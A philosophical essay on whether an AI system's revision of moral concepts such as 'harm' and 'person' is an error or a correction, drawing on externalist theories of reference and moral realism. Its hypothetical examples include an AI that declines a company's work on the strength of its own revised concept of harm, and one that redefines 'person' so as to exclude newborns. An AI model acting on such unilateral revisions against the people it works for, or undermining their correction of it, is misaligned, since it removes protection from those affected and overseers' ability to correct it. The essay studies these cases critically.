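# Whether a more capable AI's revision of moral concepts is an error or a correction

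## The question, and two examples of an AI that revises a moral concept

Moral rules depend on concepts such as harm and person. Following a rule against harming persons requires knowing what counts as harm and who counts as a person. People now give rules of this kind to AI systems. As a system learns more about the world, and about how people talk and reason, it may come to classify some cases differently from the people who wrote the rule. Such a change in what the system applies a word to is a revision of the concept, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to judge these revisions. A revision may go against the values the rule was meant to protect, or it may correct the rule writers' mistake about what their words referred to all along, and in some cases neither description fits.

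Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. As the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, nobody can give that law to a machine that has no concept of harm. Present-day instructions also depend on that concept. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's AI model Claude should behave, lists "physical, psychological, financial, societal, or other harms". The words "or other" leave the list open, so the model has to decide for itself what else counts as a harm.

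Holding a system to its makers' present concepts also has drawbacks. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, which no ant could understand, and many of the colonies collapse.

### The harm example and the person example

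Suppose a company that runs a shopping app uses an AI system instructed to avoid harm to people. At first the system counts as harm roughly what most people would, such as injury, distress, loss of money or a betrayed confidence. After studying several years of user records, it also begins to count shaping someone's desires to serve another party, even when the person never complains. One user has come to want a new phone every few months, as the app's designers intended. The user can afford the phones, enjoys them, and does not mind when told about the plan. Many people would say this user has not been harmed, but the system now classifies the case as harm and declines to help extend the scheme.

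This revision is plausible. Anthropic already treats the loss of people's "epistemic autonomy", roughly their ability to form their own views by their own reasoning, as a kind of harm. It separately defines manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It is hard to say whether the phone buyer's case fits either description. One warning sign of manipulation that Anthropic gives its model is expecting that the person would be upset to learn of the influence, and the phone buyer is not upset. If the designers are skilled enough, that sign will be missing in the cases where they have shaped people most deeply.

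In the person example, the same kind of system tries to determine who the rule protects by looking for the feature that explains why harming persons matters. It settles on self-aware planning, and so defines a person as a being that has some conception of itself as lasting through time and plans for its own future. The new definition includes some animals, perhaps the great apes, and possibly some AI systems. It excludes newborns and people with late dementia, whom whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to protect.

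The system's method is similar to one philosophers use. As *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes, they propose an analysis of a concept, such as "knowledge is justified true belief", and test it against unusual cases. Intuitions about the cases carry limited weight, and a philosopher may reject one if the analysis is good enough otherwise. The system rejected the intuition that a newborn is a person, but using this method doesn't show that its analysis was good enough to justify doing so.

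A related dispute shows how much room there is for disagreement. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whom "us" and "humanity" refer to in warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so newborns and dementia patients clearly count among us and an AI system does not. On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, and a body that machines keep alive after all mental life has ended is no longer one of us. The philosopher Toby Ord stipulates that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Sauchelli asks such writers for an account that includes our evolutionary descendants but excludes dangerous AI systems. He separates this from the question of who has rights or moral status, but anyone who tries to define "person" will face similar difficulties.

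The harm revision only adds cases, and if it is mistaken, the result is an over-cautious system and some lost sales. But the person revision also removes protection from people who cannot object.

### What a word picks out: the whale trial

A dispute about whale oil is a good way to introduce the terms because nobody's values depend on the answer. In 1818 a New York court had to decide whether "fish oil" included whale oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, lawyers for Maurice, the fish oil inspector, presented evidence that people commonly used the term that way, and cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and chemistry at Columbia, testified for the other side that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury found for the inspector after fifteen minutes.

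The word "fish" is a string of letters or sounds. A concept is what a speaker thinks with; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". The French word *poisson* expresses much the same concept as "fish". A poker player who calls a weak opponent a fish is using the same word to express a different concept. The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it truly applies to, so the extension of "fish" is everything that really is a fish, whatever anyone in the courtroom thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reference as the relation between an expression and what speakers use it to talk about. Many authors use "reference" and "extension" interchangeably, which does little harm.

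Two concepts can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, which assumes that all animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" then apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning, since someone could be sure that every animal with a heart has a heart and have no opinion about whether it has kidneys. This makes it hard to check what an AI system means by a word. The system could agree with people about every case so far and still have a different concept, and the difference would show only in a case where one concept applied and the other didn't, such as an animal with a heart and no kidneys.

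Whether Mitchill or the jury was right depends on what makes "fish" refer to what it does. An account of what makes words refer to what they do is called a metasemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a semantic theory to an anthropologist's record of a community's table manners, and a metasemantic theory to an explanation of what it is about the community that makes those its manners.

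If common usage fixes what a word refers to, "fish" included whales in 1818 and the jury was right. Semantic externalism holds that reference depends partly on the world and on other speakers, including experts. The standard example is water. Rey (1998) explains in *Concepts* that people arguably have that concept because they interact with H2O and defer to experts about it. If "fish" works the same way, whales may never have been fish, and most New Yorkers were misapplying the word. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher of biology Dupré thinks the line between whales and fish owes more to changes in culture and language than to scientific discovery. He once argued that whales were perfectly respectable fish and has since come to doubt it, but he says explicitly that scientific progress did not change his mind.

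### Four verdicts on a revision

Mitchill believed he was offering a correction, which keeps the same concept but applies it more accurately than before. A misapplication also keeps the concept but applies it less accurately, and the inspector's lawyers could have accused Mitchill of that. A revision may instead settle an open boundary by deciding cases that earlier use of the word left undecided. If nobody had ever needed to say whether a whale was a fish, a court could have ruled either way without error. Finally, a revision may change the subject by putting a different concept under the old word. Perhaps Mitchill's concept served zoology, the oil merchants' concept served trade, and the two sides were talking past each other.

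For each verdict to fit the two examples, something different would have to be true.

| Verdict | Harm example | Person example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Harm" already covered bending someone's desires to another's use; people overlooked such cases because nobody complained. | "Person" already picked out self-aware planners; people counted newborns by mistake and apes should have been in. |
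| Misapplication | "Harm" requires something the phone buyer has not suffered, such as a setback to the buyer's own interests. | "Person" covers every living human; the system took a typical feature of adults for a condition of membership. |
| Settling an open boundary | Past use decided injury and fraud but left contented victims of desire-shaping undecided. | Past use left apes and AI systems undecided. This cannot explain dropping newborns if past use clearly included them. |
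| Change of subject | The system now uses "harm" for a different concept, such as any loss of independence. | The system now uses "person" to mean "self-aware planner", a concept with a different job. |

Parts of a revision can be judged separately. Someone could hold that the system settled an open boundary when it included the apes but misapplied the concept when it excluded the newborns. I think that view is at least easier to defend than a single verdict on the whole revision.

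The four verdicts can look alike from the outside, because the system declines the same job from the shopping company under each. They also rest on the assumption that the system began with the concept people have, which Cappelen and Dever warn against. A system that produces the sentence "Lucie is high risk" may be using English words to express a content that no English speaker has, in which case there was never a shared concept to revise.

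### Reference, knowledge and action

Even if the AI's revision in the harm example is a correction, it does not follow that the system can tell, or that anyone should do as it recommends. What people's word "harm" refers to depends on metasemantics and the facts about harm. Whether the AI knows this better than people do depends on its evidence and reliability. A system might have read every recorded use of the word and still have a bias from training that skews its judgment. Whether anyone should act on the revised concept is a moral and political question that depends on the stakes, what people can check, and who has the authority to decide.

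The answers to these questions can differ. A jury could accept everything Mitchill said about whales and still find for the inspector, reasoning that the legislature wrote its law for oil merchants. A community could also adopt a new concept of person because the old one served it badly, while admitting that the concept is new.

Anthropic gives a separate answer to each question. On reference, it says that an ethical term generally means "whatever it normally does when used in that context", and it leaves the status of ethics to whatever the true theory turns out to be. On knowledge, it says it might want Claude's understanding of ethics to eventually exceed that of humans. On action, it asks Claude to defer for now, or at least not to undermine human control, because people cannot yet verify whether an AI's judgment can be trusted. Under these terms, a model that had reached the revised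 concept of harm may object to the shopping scheme and decline to work on it, but it may not sabotage its overseers' attempts to correct it, even if it is right about harm.

Acting on a revised concept can also change what the word refers to. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways people might defer to an AI system about a new word, "gloobish". They might use it to mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", which makes the deference part of the meaning and tells them very little. Or they might defer without making the deference part of the meaning, so that "gloobish" comes to mean the property the system has found. If people deferred about "harm" in this second way, a revision that began as a change of subject could become correct usage. Their later agreement with the system would not be evidence that it had been right at the start.

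### A new belief or a new goal

A system may revise its belief about what people mean by "harm", or it may revise the goal it pursues, and one can happen without the other. If a system's goal is to do what its instructions mean, a new belief about the meaning of "harm" changes its conduct at once. But training may instead have left a system with a fixed goal, such as keeping injuries and complaints low. That system may come to believe that people mean more than that by "harm", explain the point very well when asked, and still go on minimising injuries and complaints. Conversely, further training could alter a system's goal while its beliefs about what people mean stay accurate. A false belief and a goal that doesn't match what people meant are different kinds of failure and need different repairs, since only the belief can be true or false.

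OpenAI similarly separates having a view from acting on it. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, describes benefiting humanity as a goal for the company, which doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model may have an opinion about what would benefit people, but the rules and the instructions it receives are supposed to govern what it does.

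A new belief can imply that the object of a goal does not exist. One example, from the online forum LessWrong, is a religious believer who loses faith and has to rebuild motives that made sense only if God existed. Conitzer mentions a case for AI in which people care about what happens to ghosts, and a system that works for them realises that there are none. Even if the system understands what people meant by "ghost", it still has to decide what, if anything, to do for those people now.

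### The main views

Some moral realists think moral words name natural kinds, which are groupings, like water and gold, that exist in the world and support explanation and prediction. On their view, an AI system could discover that "harm" applies to more things than its users thought, and its revision of the concept would then be a correction.

Critics of that view tie the meaning of a moral word to its normative role, the part it plays in guiding action, praise and blame. If people and an AI system both use "harm" in that role but apply it to different things, these critics say the two disagree about how to act. On their account, facts about what shaped the word's use cannot settle that disagreement on their own.

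Conceptual engineering means assessing a concept and deliberately changing or replacing it. Its advocates give less weight to what a word has referred to, and ask which concept of harm or personhood people have good reason to use from now on.

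## The 1970s: how experts can show that a community misapplied a word

Until about 1970, the standard account of how names refer was the description theory. Geirsson (2005) recounts in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism* that Bertrand Russell, Gottlob Frege and others held that a name has the meaning of some description and refers to whatever fits it. If "Thales" means "the Greek philosopher who held that all is water", for example, it refers to whoever held that view. If words like "water" work the same way, experts can do little to correct how people apply them. Suppose "water" means "the clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes and rivers". People can then mistake a glass of gin for water, but they cannot all be wrong that the clear, drinkable liquid in the lake is water, and a chemist who denied it would be using the word with a different meaning.

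In the 1970s Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge each argued for semantic externalism, and the view now has wide support. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." But the three gave different accounts of what fixes reference, which differ over who can misapply a word.

### Kripke: a sample and a chain of speakers

In lectures from 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) distinguished how a name gets its reference from how later speakers inherit it. Somebody first attaches the name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people pick up the name and pass it along, and it keeps its reference as long as each of them intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Kripke says the same of species names and general terms such as "gold", in a passage that deRosset (2011) quotes in lecture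 notes.

Even a description used to introduce a name does not become the name's meaning. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, imagines a biologist who coins a name for "the species that left these footprints". The name then stands for that species, and it makes sense to say that the species might never have walked there, because a predator might have chased it off. Biologists usually name a species from a type specimen, which they keep for others to consult. The specimen may be a fragment of skeleton or an unusual member of its species, so whoever coins the name may know very little about what it refers to.

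A whole community can therefore hold false beliefs about a thing and still refer to it. If the man at the start of the chain never said that all is water, then everyone has been wrong about Thales, but they have still been talking about him. Kripke also held that such names are rigid, meaning that they refer to the same thing in every possible situation in which it exists. If water is H2O, then nothing with a different composition could have been water, even though chemists had to do a lot of work to discover what water is made of.

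### Putnam: Twin Earth and the experts next door

In his best-known argument, from 1975, Putnam imagines a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid, with a long chemical formula abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 chemistry was barely developed on either planet. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had identical thoughts and feelings, yet Putnam held that Oscar's word applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. If a traveller had brought Oscar a jug of XYZ, he and his neighbours would have called it water, and they would have been wrong.

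Putnam's explanation is that when people teach the word by pointing at a glass, they intend it to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers around them call "water". In slightly more formal terms:

> In any possible world, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" in the actual world.

Scientists may take a long time to work out what makes two samples the same liquid, and later scientists may overturn the answer. So a word can have an extension before anyone can say what that extension is.

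Putnam expected some readers to ask what right we have to impose our chemistry on people in the past, and he answered with an example about Archimedes. In a case like his, a piece of metal passes every ancient Greek test for gold, but a modern chemist can distinguish it from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold. If we then melted it in front of him and it separated into two metals, or if we showed him other ways it behaved unlike the rest of his gold, he could see the difference without knowing our theory. Putnam thought that once we explained the theory, Archimedes would agree that the piece wasn't gold. The correction relies on a standard Archimedes already had, that a piece is gold only if it is the same as the rest of the gold.

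Putnam acknowledged that the account has limits. Two liquids count as the same if they agree in important respects, and what is important depends partly on people's interests. There may also be no hidden nature to find. Tuberculosis turned out to have a single underlying cause, but the clear cases of some diseases share only a cluster of symptoms. When this happens, surface features determine what the word applies to.

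Putnam's other argument was that what a speaker's word refers to can depend on other people. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms because he relied on others in his community who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, people who wear gold rings leave it to others to test the metal. Putnam gave "chair" as an example of a word with no such division.

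Someone who calls a beech an elm is mistaken by the standards of existing experts. Nobody in 1750 could have corrected Oscar about the jug of XYZ, so his mistake did not depend on experts. He was mistaken because he meant to talk about the same liquid he usually called water, and XYZ is a different liquid.

### Burge: the patient with arthritis

In 1979 Burge extended the argument to words whose reference depends on social convention. A patient who has had arthritis for years comes to believe he also has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh, according to the review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

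Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and inner life, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" differently. McKinsey, who questions what the case proves, explains that the man's beliefs there seem to concern a broader class of rheumatoid ailments. He has no beliefs about arthritis. Nothing inside the man differs between the two situations, so Burge concludes that what the man believes depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

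Critics such as Donald Davidson think a patient who accepts the doctor's correction is only adopting local usage, like an American who starts saying "trousers" in England. On this view, the patient meant something of his own by "arthritis" and was not wrong. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, replies that people mostly defer to experts because they think experts know more about the world, so they are deferring to the reasons behind the usage. The patient's behaviour fits Jackman's account better, because he gives up a belief about his thigh and doesn't protest that he had been using the word in his own way.

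But in this case only the patient is wrong, by the standard of medical usage, so the case cannot by itself show that a whole community has misapplied a word. Jackman (2020) notes in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* that Burge's view leaves room for community-wide error, because it doesn't require accepted usage to be free of error. Putnam's earlier cases of water and gold provide examples of such error.

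### How much of this is discovery?

Any sample belongs to many kinds. The fossil used to introduce the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, so someone pointing at it could have been naming any of these kinds. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". LaPorte thinks the solution here is simple. Henry Fairfield Osborn, who published the name in 1905, said that he was naming a species, and only one of the kinds the fossil belonged to was a species. So reference needs a little description after all, to specify what sort of kind the namer means.

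That little description often leaves more than one candidate. LaPorte accepts the causal theory but denies that it makes experts' revisions into discoveries. On his account, scientists examine the samples, find several kinds that the old word could equally well have referred to, and pick one. He holds that "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in earlier speakers' language, and that scientists made it true by refining the words. This is a case of a settled boundary, although LaPorte himself calls it a change of meaning.

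Jade is a useful comparison because experts did not tell people that they had misapplied the word. The stones that people called jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. A review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses the role of chance in such histories, noting that experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish but let them go on using "jade" for both minerals. The review also discusses the word "species". Before Darwin, people took a species to include all the relatives of its members. When biologists accepted that all living things are related, they could have concluded that there is only one species, but they dropped the old condition instead.

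LaPorte's argument is convincing about whales. People discovered facts about whale anatomy, but those facts did not determine what "fish" covered. His same claim about chemical kinds is harder to accept, because Archimedes' odd piece of metal does behave differently from the rest. Still, Jackman gives a reason to take the claim seriously. Platinum passed the old tests for gold. By the time miners found large deposits of it in South Africa in the 1920s, chemists had long been able to tell the two metals apart, so they classified the deposits as platinum. If all that platinum had entered circulation before modern chemistry, people might well have ended up with two kinds of gold, as they have two kinds of jade.

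An AI system that claims to have discovered what "harm" refers to could be in the same position. It may have learned a lot about the cases and then chosen one of several ways to decide which of them count as harm, without noticing that it made a choice.

### Can later speakers settle what earlier ones meant?

Jackman agrees that past use often leaves a word's extension open, but he thinks later use can settle what the word meant all along, a view called temporal externalism. In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), Jackman illustrates it with an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. An islander, Edwin, sees a plane overhead and calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. Had he first found a plane on the ground, he would have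 said that it was not an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that aves are not the only things that fly. Either way, he thinks he has learned something about aves, and it doesn't occur to him that he has changed what he means by the word.

Something similar happened with zebras. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type found in Kenya. They later gave another name to a different-looking type found in what is now Zimbabwe, and then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species and said they had discovered how far it ranges.

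Hartry Field's theory of partial reference treats these cases more cautiously. On this theory, the early word "ave" refers partly to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "All aves lay eggs" would then have no truth value before the planes came. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive argument for his view over this one. His main evidence is that we read later distinctions back into earlier speech. For instance, we take people in the seventeenth century to have been talking about gold, not gold-or-platinum.

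The view that later use can fix a word's earlier meaning seems to imply that whoever speaks last must be right. Gary Ebbs objects that such a view "collapses the logical distinction between belief and truth". It would make an AI system right about "harm" simply because its way of talking had come to dominate.

One of Jackman's answers is that later use counts only if it settles on what he calls an accessible equilibrium. This is a consistent way of using the word that keeps enough of people's firmly held beliefs and applications, where no other consistent use would keep significantly more. English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes. Today's narrower use was not accessible to them, so they were not wrong to call boys "girls", and the word has changed its meaning since.

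The reasons for a change in usage matter too. People came to use the brand name "zipper" for all such fasteners because the brand was successful, and that kind of change is not evidence of what anyone meant before. Jessica Brown objected that if linguists in 1820 had predicted a wider use of "Grant's zebra", zoologists would not have treated the prediction as evidence about zebras. Jackman agrees, but points out that a linguist's prediction would normally concern changes of the "zipper" kind. If a zoologist predicted that people would stop calling sloths mammals because sloths had turned out to be cold-blooded egg layers, that would give everyone a reason to stop now.

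Jackman replies to Ebbs that future speakers can also be wrong. He suggests that a word means whatever would make as many of its users' commitments true as possible, taking past, present and future use together. Suppose chemists adopt a test for gold that platinum fails, but nobody ever runs it on certain platinum bars. On his view, those bars are not gold, even if everyone calls them gold forever.

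These replies show that the last speaker can be mistaken. They are less helpful in cases with more than one accessible equilibrium, where the outcome depends on an accident such as whether Edwin first sees a plane in the air or on the ground. Such a revision becomes a correction only in hindsight, and a different revision would have become one if events had gone differently. This gives little support to an AI system that claims to know better now. Jackman also accepts that if a community splits and the two halves settle on incompatible uses, neither half is entitled to say what their predecessors meant. So if people considered a system's new use of "harm" and rejected it, the system could not appeal to temporal externalism to show that they had meant it all along.

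Whether the view is true of a word may depend on whether its speakers are disposed to re-evaluate their own use when they learn how later speakers use the word, as Jussi Haukioja proposes in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019). He expects speakers to have this disposition for some natural kind terms. They might have it for "zebra" but not for "harm".

### When an expert's revision is a correction

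Taken together, these arguments suggest that an expert's revision corrects a community's use of a word when three conditions hold:

1. **Shared reference.** The expert's word and the community's word refer to the same thing, usually because both go back to the same samples through a chain of speakers.
2. **Better tracking.** The expert's way of classifying cases follows that thing more closely than the community's way does.
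3. **Deference.** The community uses the word in a way that leaves room for people with such knowledge to correct it.

Shared reference is the most demanding condition. It requires that earlier use of the word had already picked out one kind, which LaPorte denies for "fish". If earlier use had not picked out one kind, experts can only decide where to draw the word's boundary, however good their evidence about whales.

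Better tracking requires more than consistency or confidence, because a system could consistently apply a bad definition of harm to a million cases. In the gold example, the chemist has authority because anyone can see that the odd metal behaves differently in the furnace.

Experts can correct how other people use a word because those people defer to them about what it applies to. Without that deference, Samuel Mitchill could be right about zoology and the New York merchants could still be right about what they meant by "fish oil". The experts need not exist when people first use the word. Nobody in 1750 could test for XYZ, but people intended "water" to cover more of the same liquid, so chemists could later correct them.

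### Harm and person, if moral words work like "water"

In the 1980s Richard Boyd proposed that moral words work in roughly this way, and Geirsson notes that Boyd counted deference to experts among the things that tie a word to its referent. Suppose Boyd was right, and suppose also that an AI system's words can refer as people's words do. The second assumption does not follow from the first, but *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) defends an externalist account of what such systems represent.

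The samples of harm would be things like injuries, distress, thefts and betrayed confidences. They may share some underlying nature, and shaping a person's desires to serve someone else may have that nature too. If so, the contented phone buyer has been harmed all along, and his lack of complaint matters no more than XYZ's resemblance to water. But the samples could also have two natures, as jade does, with the phone buyer's case sharing only one. Then whether to call him harmed would be partly a matter of decision. Or the samples could turn out like the diseases that are only clusters of symptoms. Harm would then be little more than the pain, loss and complaint that usually go with it, and the phone buyer, who shows none of these, would not be harmed.

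The system's evidence does not yet settle which of these possibilities is true. Years of user records make the system a good judge of how the app shaped people's desires. To show that this shaping is harm, the records would need to provide evidence like that from the furnace test on the odd piece of metal. For example, they might show that people whose desires the designers shaped later fare much as cheated or injured people do, whether or not they ever complain.

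It is also doubtful that people defer to experts here. They rely on toxicologists to judge whether a chemical harms the liver, but they have no comparable experts on whether a contented customer has been harmed. In that use, "harm" may be more like "chair" than "gold". If people adopted the system's usage only because its warnings appeared in every app, that would be the "zipper" kind of change. So the harm revision could be a correction, but the system has not shown that it is.

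The revision of "person" is harder to defend because of the qua problem. Adults are the obvious samples of persons, but they are self-aware planners, living human beings and creatures that can suffer, and the system has picked one of these kinds without a remark like Osborn's to guide it. Newborns are also among the samples. Putnam required sameness only with most of the samples, so a few may be mistakes, like the occasional bit of platinum in the gold supply. But it is difficult to see newborns as that kind of mistake, because every adult sample used to be one. The system's definition also does badly on Jackman's test, since a definition that admitted the apes and kept the newborns would preserve far more of what people firmly believe. The system's definition is therefore not an accessible equilibrium, and the system has probably changed the subject.

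A defender of the system could correctly answer that firmly held beliefs about persons have been terribly wrong before. Many slaveholders would have refused to treat enslaved people as persons, whatever anyone showed them, and externalism is attractive partly because it lets us say that they were mistaken. But enslaved people were living human beings, could suffer, and planned their lives, so the slaveholders were wrong whichever of these kinds "person" refers to. Newborns belong to only some of the kinds, so the case for excluding them depends entirely on the system having picked the right one. The case for including the apes depends on the same choice, though few people are as sure that an ape is not a person as they are that a newborn is one.

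## The 1980s: moral words treated as names of natural kinds

Philosophers who wanted to treat moral words like "water" first had to answer the open question argument, which G. E. Moore published in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* gives the example of defining "good" as "conducive to human welfare". A person who understands both expressions can still sensibly ask whether something that promotes welfare is good, but it would be silly to ask whether something that promotes welfare promotes welfare. Moore concluded that the two expressions differ in meaning. Since he could ask the same kind of question about any other natural property, he held that goodness is not a natural property. For decades, his argument discouraged most philosophers from identifying goodness with a natural property.

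In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd rejected Moore's last step. "Water" and "H2O" also differ in meaning, and people could once sensibly ask whether water is H2O, but water is H2O. As Geirsson explains, Boyd thinks "good" has a synthetic definition, which people have to discover by investigation rather than by reflecting on the word. Moore's question may stay open only because nobody has finished investigating.

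This reply answers an objection to the view that goodness is a natural property, but it isn't evidence for that view. Similarly, in the harm example, competent speakers don't find it obvious that the contented phone buyer has been harmed, but on Boyd's view that counts neither for nor against the AI system's revision.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) answers Moore without relying on a theory of reference. He calls his definitions "reforming" and grants that nobody can prove a definition, so whether it is right always remains somewhat open. He judges a definition by whether the word can still be used to evaluate things and whether it helps to build good empirical theories. Such a definition is partly a proposal about how to use a word, so an AI system that followed Railton's method could not present its new definition of harm as purely a discovery.

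### Boyd's condition for reference

Boyd's theory covers scientific and moral words alike. Leaving aside degenerate cases, his condition is roughly this:

> A term *t* refers to a kind *k* if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with *t* approximately true of *k*.

For example, people may recognise the kind at least in easy cases, teach each other roughly true beliefs about it, and defer to those who know more. When such mechanisms exist, the kind regulates how people use the word, so philosophers call the relation causal regulation. Väyrynen's simpler version of the condition, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, is that "good" refers to goodness if at least some people, in ordinary circumstances, are fairly good at finding out about it and show this in how they use the word.

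In Kripke's theory, someone introduces the word by pointing at a sample. This account instead requires people to keep learning about the thing, though they can be badly wrong about it in the meantime. Boyd says that Newton's followers were talking about mass despite being wrong about the structure of space and time. He also thinks that people who believed God's will defines goodness were mistaken but still talking about goodness, because human well-being also guided what they called good.

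Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, objects that surface features often regulate how people use a word. Suppose explorers found reptiles that looked exactly like tigers. The features that lead people to call something a tiger would lead them to call these reptiles tigers too, so Geirsson thinks Boyd must accept that they are tigers. A similar argument would count against the harm revision, because pain and complaint guide much of our use of "harm".

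The words "over time" in Boyd's condition weaken the objection. Once zoologists had dissected a few of the reptiles, people who defer to zoologists would stop calling them tigers. The same reply works for "harm" only if something could correct people's use of that word as dissection would correct their use of "tiger", and it is less clear what that would be.

### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd describes a type of kind that lies between water, which has a single hidden nature, and some diseases, which turned out to be only sets of symptoms. He calls it a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the term for how a body keeps its temperature steady. Several properties often occur together because some of them promote others, or because an underlying mechanism maintains them, and their occurring together has important effects. For example, the members of a biological species share many features,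 though often imperfectly, and interbreeding helps to keep those features together. The definition of such a kind includes the mechanisms as well as the properties, and only investigation can show which ones belong.

Boyd's everyday example is health. Medical research can settle some hard cases about who is healthier than whom, sometimes in surprising ways, but no amount of research would settle them all.

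He proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of this kind, made up of the things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are physical, and others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation, satisfying one need helps satisfy others. Mutual respect, democracy, fairly equal social relations and access to education also help hold the cluster together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these things or strengthens the mechanisms that bind them. The cluster belongs to society as a whole, because in the right conditions meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

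Boyd offers this as a worked example of how moral realism could be true and admits it rests on optimistic claims about people. If human needs mostly conflicted, there would be no such cluster for "good" to refer to.

David Brink, another realist, proposed in 1989 that moral words refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify their characters, actions and institutions to one another. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects, among other things, that moral explanation already relies on morally loaded uses of words such as "human" and "person". If so, Brink's account would help little with the person example, because we would have to know who counts as a person before we could say who people owe a justification to.

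### What would show that shaping desires is a harm

Boyd works out his theory only for "good", but he says that we recognise moral talk, even in other languages, by its concern with human goods and harms. A matching account of harm could start from clear cases. The cluster might include injury, lasting distress, loss of money, betrayal and loss of control over one's own life. These tend to cause one another. An injury can lead to losing a job, money troubles strain friendships and limit choices, and someone betrayed by a friend may be slower to accept help.

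Railton describes a process, which he calls the wants/interests mechanism, that could explain what binds these harms together. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. For Railton, Lonnie's objective interest is roughly what a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want, which here is clear fluids. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never know why they help.

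Feedback of this kind helps people recover from many harms, because they notice that something is going badly and change what they do. Someone who loses it is more exposed to all the other harms, so damage to this feedback is a good candidate for the mechanism that makes the harms in the cluster occur together. Shaping a person's desires to serve someone else could damage it by making the person feel satisfied while their interests suffer. Railton points out that culture can instil wants that conflict with people's interests, and that members of a group may feel no frustration even though their society discounts their interests. The phone buyer may be in that position.

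But parents and teachers shape desires too, and Boyd counts education among the things that hold human goods together. The AI system therefore needs evidence about what this app does. Suppose the company had released the feature to some users at random, so that the system could compare them with similar users who never had it. Several findings would support the revision:

- The users whose desires the app shaped later lose more savings, sleep or friendships than the others.
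- They find it harder to change what they want when their circumstances change. For example, a phone buyer who loses his job borrows money to keep buying phones.
- Both patterns hold among users who never complain.
- The differences shrink after the company removes the feature.

If the users did as well as everyone else on all these measures, the system would have much less reason to count the shaping as harm, though people might still object to it on other grounds.

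Boyd and Railton could disagree about a phone buyer who does well on every measure. If he would still want new phones when fully informed, Railton may have to say that the phones are good for him, however he came to want them. On Boyd's account, control over one's own life is probably a need in itself, so losing it could be a harm even if nothing else went wrong. It would then matter whether this man has lost control, which is unclear because he knows about the plan and doesn't mind.

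### Slavery as the model of a correction

Realists often use changing views of slavery as an example of moral correction. On their account, defenders and opponents of slavery used moral words to refer to the same things, but the defenders applied those words incorrectly.

A critic could reply that slaveholders' interests, not human well-being, regulated their use of moral words. Boyd considers a similar objection about the divine right of kings. He agrees that the doctrine served kings and aristocrats. But he argues that it could do so only because talk of rights was often connected with other people's real needs, since otherwise a king's claim to a right would have impressed nobody. The same reasoning applies to slaveholders who called slavery good or just.

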